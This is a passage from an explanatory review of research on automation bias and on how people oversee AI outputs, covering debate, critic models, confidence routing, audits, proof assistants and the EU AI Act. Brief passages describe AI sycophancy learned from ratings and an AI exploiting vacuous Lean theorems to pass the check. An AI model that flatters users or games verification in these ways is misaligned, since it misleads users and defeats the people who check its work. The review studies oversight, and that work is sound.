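In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists would follow false suggestions from an AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

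| Radiologists | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, as it did with Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Still, even very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

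The doctors in the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed mostly resisted wrong advice, but they had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The radiologists in the mammogram study graded each image with the AI's suggestion already in view, and had just seen ten good suggestions in a row. Either difference could explain why the radiologists followed wrong advice so much more often.

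It is unclear how well experience protects people from machine errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read brain scans with and without an AI that marked some harmless features as possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. However, there were only about three readers at each level, and AI errors did affect very experienced radiologists in the larger mammogram study.

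When an AI misses a cancer, a radiologist may miss it too, which is an error of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, as one would expect if the main problem is that people don't check.

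Even people who read the evidence correctly can follow a machine's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who saw wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they had graded the image correctly, they still changed their recommendation for the patient's care to match the wrong estimate.

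### The same accuracy with fewer corrections

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight sets of questions, such as whether an AI's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which statements about a culture are true. Three people judged each item without AI help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

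Shi and colleagues call the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong the *opportunity*, because a person could correct the AI there. They call the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong the *risk*, because a person could spoil a good answer. This table compares committees working alone with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
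|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always chose the right answer when either of them had it would reach 78.0%, which is 12.7 points above Sonnet. The largest possible gain over the better of the two always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

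The committees corrected about 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, or 12.7% of all items. Neither figure measures how much people could add in everyday use, because the researchers looked for tasks that were hard for AI systems, on which a trial system had scored below 70%.

The committees' errors correlated with the AI systems' errors at about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. So people could correct errors that a second AI would have shared, even though the committees were slightly less accurate than either system.

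In one kind of help, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| Kind of help | Committee accuracy, alone → helped | Correction rate, alone → helped | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
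| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because committees with help did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. An employer who measured only accuracy would conclude that the help had almost no effect. But with Sonnet's candidates, the share of all items that committees got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7% (20.6% of the 34.7% that Sonnet got wrong). As a result, even someone who always picked the correct answer when either the committee or Sonnet had it would score only about 72%, down from 78%.

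The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups differently. But Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, probably in part because Sonnet couldn't search the web when writing the candidates.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The correction rates are also based on the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave when tested alone, which weren't always the advice raters saw. Still, corrections fell sharply with both kinds of help, which fits the experiments on radiologists.

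Another way to use people's corrections is to collect the person's and the machine's answers separately and have a program choose between them for each item, which researchers call routing. Shi and colleagues tested routing on 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

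Most of the rules relied on confidence, which was a poor guide to which answer was right. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64%. On some household tasks that the robot should have refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked. One rule used this consistency as its measure of confidence and so discarded 39 correct human answers.

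### Fluent wording

A student who hasn't read a book tends to write vaguely about it, and her teacher notices. Readers also take hesitation, misused terms and muddled structure as signs of ignorance. A language model can write a polished paragraph about a book that doesn't exist, so readers can no longer rely on these signs to alert them to errors.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also confused separate qualities of an answer, such as correctness and relevance.

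Researchers would need to show people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy versions to isolate the effect of fluency. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no clinical study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. Fluency can't fully explain why people miss machine errors, because the cockpit aid gave brief prompts and the radiologists saw only a suggested grade.

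### Explanations

Explanations can make people more confident in an AI's answer without helping them judge it, as in the experiments Koch cites. A reader who sees that each step follows from the last may not ask whether the starting point is true. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong.

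One of their own items shows how this can happen. A user asks an assistant which statement about eating disorders fits the user's "demographic trend", and the assistant picks "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asks about their gender, the assistant replies that it has no information about it. Three raters working alone all judged this deceptive, which was the correct answer. Other raters saw Sonnet's argument that the assistant had truthfully said what it didn't know, and two of those three judged the reply honest. The argument is reasonable if one reads only the last message. (Shi and colleagues chose this item because the help had an unusually large effect on it.)

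Breaking a question into steps can mislead people in a similar way. On the questions about culture, Gemini had filled in 96% of the intermediate answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of supplying what it lacked. On one question about a Danish film director, the three raters saw Gemini's intermediate steps but not its final answer, which was right. Each rater started from a different suggested fact and named a different wrong director.

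Correct explanations probably account for some of the accuracy that raters gained where the AI was right. But a reader who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one will also be misled by the bad ones.

### Agreement with the user's own view

A landlord who believes he can keep a tenant's deposit might ask a chatbot whether he is right. He will probably look up the law if the answer is no, but he has little reason to if the answer is yes.

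The same habit could explain why students in Evans and colleagues' experiment accepted believable conclusions, and why so many people in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed the chatbot when it gave the tempting wrong answer. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither experiment measured how carefully people checked answers they already agreed with.

An answer is more likely to be right when two sources agree on it, but often by less than people think. In the comparison with Sonnet, the committee and Sonnet were both right on 49.8% of items and both wrong on 22.0%. If they gave the same wrong answer every time both were wrong, an answer they agreed on would be right 69% of the time (49.8 / 71.8), only slightly more often than Sonnet's answers alone (65.3%). The true figure is higher if they sometimes gave different wrong answers, which is impossible on questions with only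 two options.

Training can weaken the signal further. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that match their own views, the AI learns to agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy. Its agreement then reflects what the landlord already believes and is very weak evidence about the law.

### Persuasion

Skill at arguing can make a wrong answer persuasive as well as a right one. Sonnet's candidate answers gave a rough test of this, because raters saw an argument for each answer without knowing which one Sonnet preferred. On some items, Sonnet preferred a wrong answer when another candidate was right. Among raters who picked one of the candidates on these items, only 11% chose the right one on the deception questions, and 16% did on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Both sets of questions had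 two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

Sonnet probably wrote a stronger case for the answer it favoured. On the eating-disorder item, it introduced the correct reading only with "one could argue". Raters might also have leaned towards the wrong answer on these items without help, so persuasion may not explain the whole result.

Two AI systems arguing against each other may do better, because exposing the other's weak points helps each one win. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which such debates raised the accuracy of weaker judges from 60% to 88%. The debaters had information that the judges lacked, and Kenton and colleagues later found smaller gains, or none, in other settings. Persuasive arguments can therefore help people reach the right answer under some conditions, but people can't assume that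 the more convincing answer is right.

When developers train an AI to stop making the mistakes reviewers notice, the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers, 60 of them obviously wrong and 40 convincing. A reviewer who catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the convincing ones catches 54 + 8 = 62. If the developer then removes all the obvious mistakes, she catches only 8 of the remaining 40, so her correction rate falls from 62% to 20% even though she is just as careful. The AI has improved, but someone who remembers her earlier rate will overestimate how much safer her review makes it.

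### When errors are rare

Reviewing an AI's outputs can add errors, just as overruling a formula can, especially when the AI is usually right. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer catches ten of these but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good outputs (5%). She replaces all 59 with her own answers, which are right 80% of the time. This fixes eight errors but spoils about ten good outputs, leaving about 22 errors, two more than before the review.

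The result depends mainly on the assumption that her replacements are right 80% of the time. If they were right more than about 83% of the time, the review would reduce errors. It would also help if she rechecked the outputs she had flagged and restored most of the good ones. The count treats all errors as equally harmful.

The same reviewer is far more useful when the AI is worse:

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Errors fixed | Good outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
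|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9.8 | about 22 |
| 50 | 20 | 9.5 | about 40 |
| 200 | 80 | 8 | 128 |

At these rates, she fixes as many outputs as she spoils when about 24 in 1,000 are wrong to begin with. Below that, there are so many good outputs that even a small share of false alarms spoils more than she fixes.

The table optimistically assumes that the reviewer works just as carefully when the AI is better. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor a system that rarely fails get worse at it the longer they watch. They also cite a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If the reviewer became less attentive and caught only six of the 20 errors, but flagged as many good outputs as before, about 25 errors would remain.

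## Ways of catching machine errors, and how well they work

Telling reviewers to be careful won't help much when their attention fades as the AI gets better. Researchers have instead tried changing what reviewers see and when they see it, or adding checks that depend less on their attention.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they continue a procedure. For example, a hospital might require doctors to name a second possible diagnosis before they accept the first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

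One study analysed answers from 199 people who were shown pictures of meals and asked to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for one with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap for each meal, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate, such as the rice beside a curry.

Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

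| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers. But people who faced them still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Over all the meals, the obstacles made no real difference. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so the table implies that people got about 72% of those right when they saw the suggestion at once and about 67% when they faced an obstacle. Their extra caution apparently led them to reject some good advice. The doctors in the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, who also answered first, rejected some good advice too.

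The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no special support to answering first. But answering first has the practical advantage of leaving a record of what the person thought. An employer needs that record to find out how many of the AI's errors the person could have corrected.

Stopping to think helps only if a person can then see the mistake, as with the missed ingredient, which was visible in the picture. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, a task where nobody can look up the answer. Three ways of forcing people to stop and think failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

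Errors are also hard to catch in long documents. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans for office writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. One group took a short quiz on the assumptions behind the plan. Another chose the plan's most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

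The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the quiz "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who took the quiz accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who did the what-if exercise, but not significantly fewer than the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the quiz group had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than the control group (odds ratio 0.45).

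Dropout may also have made the groups different. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in turn, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the quiz group, so about a quarter of those assigned to the quiz seem to have dropped out. Those who stayed may have been more patient than average.

Another method is to show people the evidence an AI found without its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, online raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. On 280 sentences that a fact-checking AI was unsure about, raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, a significant improvement.

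When the researchers added the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence, the improvement was no longer significant. Raters who saw all three did worse than raters without help on sentences that the AI had got wrong. The evidence alone, like the questions that Danry and colleagues tried, gave people no verdict to copy.

Giving people two answers to choose from doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on 122 items where an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people when it was right but did not significantly help them when it was wrong.

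### Confidence that tracks errors

A reviewer could focus on the doubtful cases if she knew which ones they were. She can use the AI's confidence to identify them only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Li and Steyvers (2025) call this property metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*. Like Shi and colleagues, they measure it by how often a random right answer comes with more confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. An AI can be perfectly calibrated without this sensitivity, like a person who predicts every coin toss with 50% confidence.

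In one experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials and learned the correct answer after every trial.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal use of the advice |
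|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the people were. But it signalled its uncertainty so well that people using it were right 78% of the time, which matched their best result with the more accurate AIs.

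The last column applies a formula from the paper to each group's accuracy before advice. An ideal user follows the AI whenever its confidence is high enough that it is more likely to be right than she is. With a perfect signal, she would follow all of the AI's right answers and rely on herself for the rest. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and hers is *h*, she would score

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

For the last row, this gives 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 81%. The 99% signal isn't quite perfect, so the full formula gives 78%. The formula assumes she is equally confident on every trial, which real people aren't. The first group even did slightly better than the supposed ideal.

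Every group came within a few points of the ideal, so people can use a good confidence signal when they get one. But participants learned to do this by finding out 100 times in half an hour whether the confidence was justified. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease doesn't get that much feedback. Each group also had only 21 to 23 people.

The signal is often weaker outside the laboratory. On the questions that Shi and colleagues collected, Sonnet's stated confidence had a sensitivity of about 73%. This is close to the second row of the table, where people with the AI did only three points better than the AI alone.

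Confidence can also determine which cases a person sees. This routing failed on average in the tests by Shi and colleagues, but it worked for Google DeepMind's fact-checking AI. The AI judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when human raters decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

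The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly too high, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. A larger problem is that the raters saw only the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. The figures imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and that only about 111 of those were among the 280. It was confident about the other 125, so more than half of its errors went unchecked.

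### Critics and debate

A second AI can check an answer for errors, however confident the first AI was. It acts as a critic if it lists possible faults and leaves a person to decide which are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to review computer code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

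In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version called debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of a 200-line budget. The judge can ask each AI for the totals of the first and second halves instead of adding up every line herself. The AIs must disagree about at least one half, so she asks them to split that half the same way. After about eight splits, a single disputed line remains, which she can compare with the receipt. Most questions don't divide this neatly, so researchers have had to test whether debate works on them.

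*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results on debate as mixed. Short debates didn't help judges in 2022. Debate worked better in 2023, when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, as in the later experiment by Khan and colleagues.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on subjects where people already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for a side the researchers had assigned at random.

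Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over the adviser was less than five percentage points and could be due to chance.

The comparison favored debate, though, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half of the time. The paper's counts imply that people finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions where the adviser was right and 37% where it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would match debate, and one that was right more often would do better than debate. Many AI systems are right more than 70% of the time on the questions people ask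 them.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied that more realistic case. Their 192 participants each answered four hard questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right. The AI had got three of each person's four questions (75%) right when asked directly beforehand. After questioning it, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its direct answers.

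Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, much like a debate with one turn each. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped people on the questions the AI had got wrong.

Some people caught the AI's errors. In 72 conversations, someone reached the right answer even though the AI's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, people got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation.

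A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues let people check an AI's answers online. Checking made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Advice to "look it up" may therefore fail if people mainly look for evidence that the AI is right.

Google DeepMind also showed raters a one-turn debate in one version of the fact-checking task. These raters weren't significantly more accurate than raters without help, and they did significantly worse than raters who saw only the evidence.

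In the most recent of these tests, the debaters had no hidden text. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before human judges. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but barely changed with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

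The rise was significant, but the debate group's final score was only 57.6% on questions with two options. Based on the percentages, the group had about 92 judges, which is too few to show clearly that they did better than guessing. Their nine-point lead over the adviser group could also be chance. So the experiment is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

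Debate didn't consistently help AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no initial beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant.

A critic or opponent can't expose an error it shares, and in both of these human debate experiments the two debaters were copies of the same system. Debate may also become less reliable as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but success in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

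### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, programs called proof assistants can check every step of an argument, so a reader doesn't have to rely on how convincing it sounds. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions.

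Fluent wording therefore can't conceal an invalid step, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. An author can still leave a marked gap or add a convenient assumption, but Lean can list everything a proof relies on. If the list contains nothing unusual and the kernel works correctly, the formal theorem follows from the definitions.

Someone still has to check that the formal theorem is the one people meant, because it is easy to state the wrong one. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n* is therefore false in Lean, because the left side is 1 when *n* is 0.

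Lean would not accept a proof of that statement, so the author would at least discover the problem. A statement that is true only because it applies to nothing is more dangerous. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such numbers to serve as exceptions. In a long theorem, contradictory conditions could be harder to notice. An AI that searches for any proof Lean will accept might find that loophole first, like Smith's program that returned 1 and 14.

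On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI system it hasn't released, many of them with Lean proofs (OpenAI, 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician can skip the proof and concentrate on whether the theorem and its definitions match the claim in the ordinary text. Otherwise she has to examine the whole argument, which may take weeks, and a polished argument may still mislead her.

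She has several ways to test a formal theorem. She can try to prove that at least one object meets its conditions, which would expose the empty theorem about even primes. She can try it on cases where she already knows the answer. A colleague who hasn't seen the formal version can translate the ordinary claim into Lean, and the two of them can then try to prove that the versions are equivalent.

A formal proof helps so much because checking what the theorem states usually takes far less work than checking the proof. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Proof assistants can rarely save people this work in medicine or law. For example, nobody has a formal definition of pneumonia that would let Lean check a diagnosis.

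### Independent checks

When no proof is available, people usually get a second opinion. How much this helps depends more on whether the reviewers miss different errors than on how many reviewers there are.

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and a checking program can detect only 60 of them. Each copy of the program catches 90% of those 60, so one copy catches 54 and five copies together catch almost all 60. A person who catches 40% of all errors, whether or not the program can detect them, would catch only 40 on her own. But if she checks after one copy has caught 54, she catches about 18 of the remaining 46, which brings the total to about 72, compared with 60 for five copies of the program.

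Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in panels of AI judges. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In panels that mixed different systems with different assigned personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

In the panels of copies, judges tended to adopt the majority view whether or not it was right. Minority judges with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it. Human groups in the same project gained most from voting. With votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while discussing the debate added no significant gain. Discussion can destroy the independence of judgement that voting preserves.

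#### A second AI or a person

A second AI can cheaply check every answer, but it may share the first one's errors. If the first AI summarises a contract wrongly because a page is missing, a second AI given the same pages will probably approve the summary.

A reviewer who has information the AI lacked could catch its mistake, but one who only rereads the AI's work adds less. In a test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

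If 50 of 1,000 AI ratings were wrong, experts with these rates would flag 22 of the wrong ones and 95 correct ones, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken. The experts caught 40% of the cases where the AI had missed something and 51% of those where it had reported something that wasn't there. They often doubted a wrong rating without changing their own.

#### Random audits

An organisation can't check every AI output thoroughly, but it can check a random sample that way. The sample has to include outputs that the AI was confident about and nobody questioned. Otherwise the audit would miss errors like the 125 in Google DeepMind's fact-checking test.

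An audit measures how often errors occur, but it finds only the errors in the sample. If auditors check *n* random outputs and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. With 300 clean outputs, the limit is 1%. They would need about 30,000 clean outputs to show that a disastrous error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, so audits provide little information about the rarest errors.

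Two auditors who work separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors in a sample and the other finds 15, with ten in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's errors, so she presumably found about half of all the errors. Since she found 15, there would be about 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five remain. If both auditors tend to miss the same kinds of errors, their findings will overlap more and they will underestimate how many errors are left.

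An organisation can plant errors, as in the EduPanel test, to find out how many its reviewers catch. It should keep doing this, since reviewers may become less attentive over time.

#### Comparison with outcomes

Comparing an AI's predictions with what eventually happened is the most independent check, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the case. A lender can see which borrowers repaid, and a hospital can see which patients got worse. This check is also the most likely to reveal that an AI has been predicting the wrong thing, as the program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined had been.

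It takes time to learn outcomes, and some never become known. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, though it could find out by lending to a small random group of them, at some cost. A hospital can't ethically run a similar test by sending home a random group of patients it believes are in danger.

### Rules that require a human overseer

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of machine errors by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also says they should be able to remain aware of automation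 bias.

Two people must separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. Checking separately makes the two judgments somewhat independent, but both people may still be relying on the same blurred photograph.

The requirement isn't in force yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

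In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people often can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because they let a government adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person is in charge, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

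The evidence gives Green's first objection a good deal of support. Knowing about automation bias doesn't seem to prevent it, for instance. Google DeepMind's researchers warned raters in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, but the raters still relied too much on the AI's verdicts when these came with its reasoning or confidence.

But people do sometimes catch machine errors, as Petrov and the child-welfare staff who discounted faulty scores did. The power to stop a system is also useful even if its overseer rarely catches individual errors. For example, if an audit shows that a hospital's AI misses one kind of tumour, someone needs the authority to switch it off that day.

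Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to let the public review the evidence. Article 14 could come closer to this standard if regulators read "effectively" as requiring test results, not just the presence of an overseer. A company would then have to report how many planted errors its overseers caught and how many good outputs they made worse.

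### Which check suits which error

The table matches common kinds of error with the checks most likely to catch them. The last column lists checks that would probably miss them.

| Kind of error | Most useful check | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip that varies from run to run | Running the AI again, or a second AI | A quick read of fluent text |
| A tempting answer that the user also believes | A critic that points to a step she can check | Asking her to answer first |
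| A finding that the AI failed to report | A person who searches before she sees the AI's result | Reviewing only what the AI flagged |
| A confident error that many AI systems share | A random audit, or a person with different information | More AI systems, or routing by confidence |
| An invalid step in a mathematical proof | A proof assistant | Judging how convincing the proof sounds |
| A formal theorem that doesn't say what its author meant | A person who reads the theorem and tests it on known cases | A proof assistant |
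| A missing fact about one case | A person who knows the fact, with a way to enter it | A second AI with the same records |
| A prediction of the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness | Comparison with the outcomes that matter | Any test of how well the AI predicts cost |
| A rare and disastrous error | A delay before anyone acts, and the power to stop | A random audit of ordinary size |
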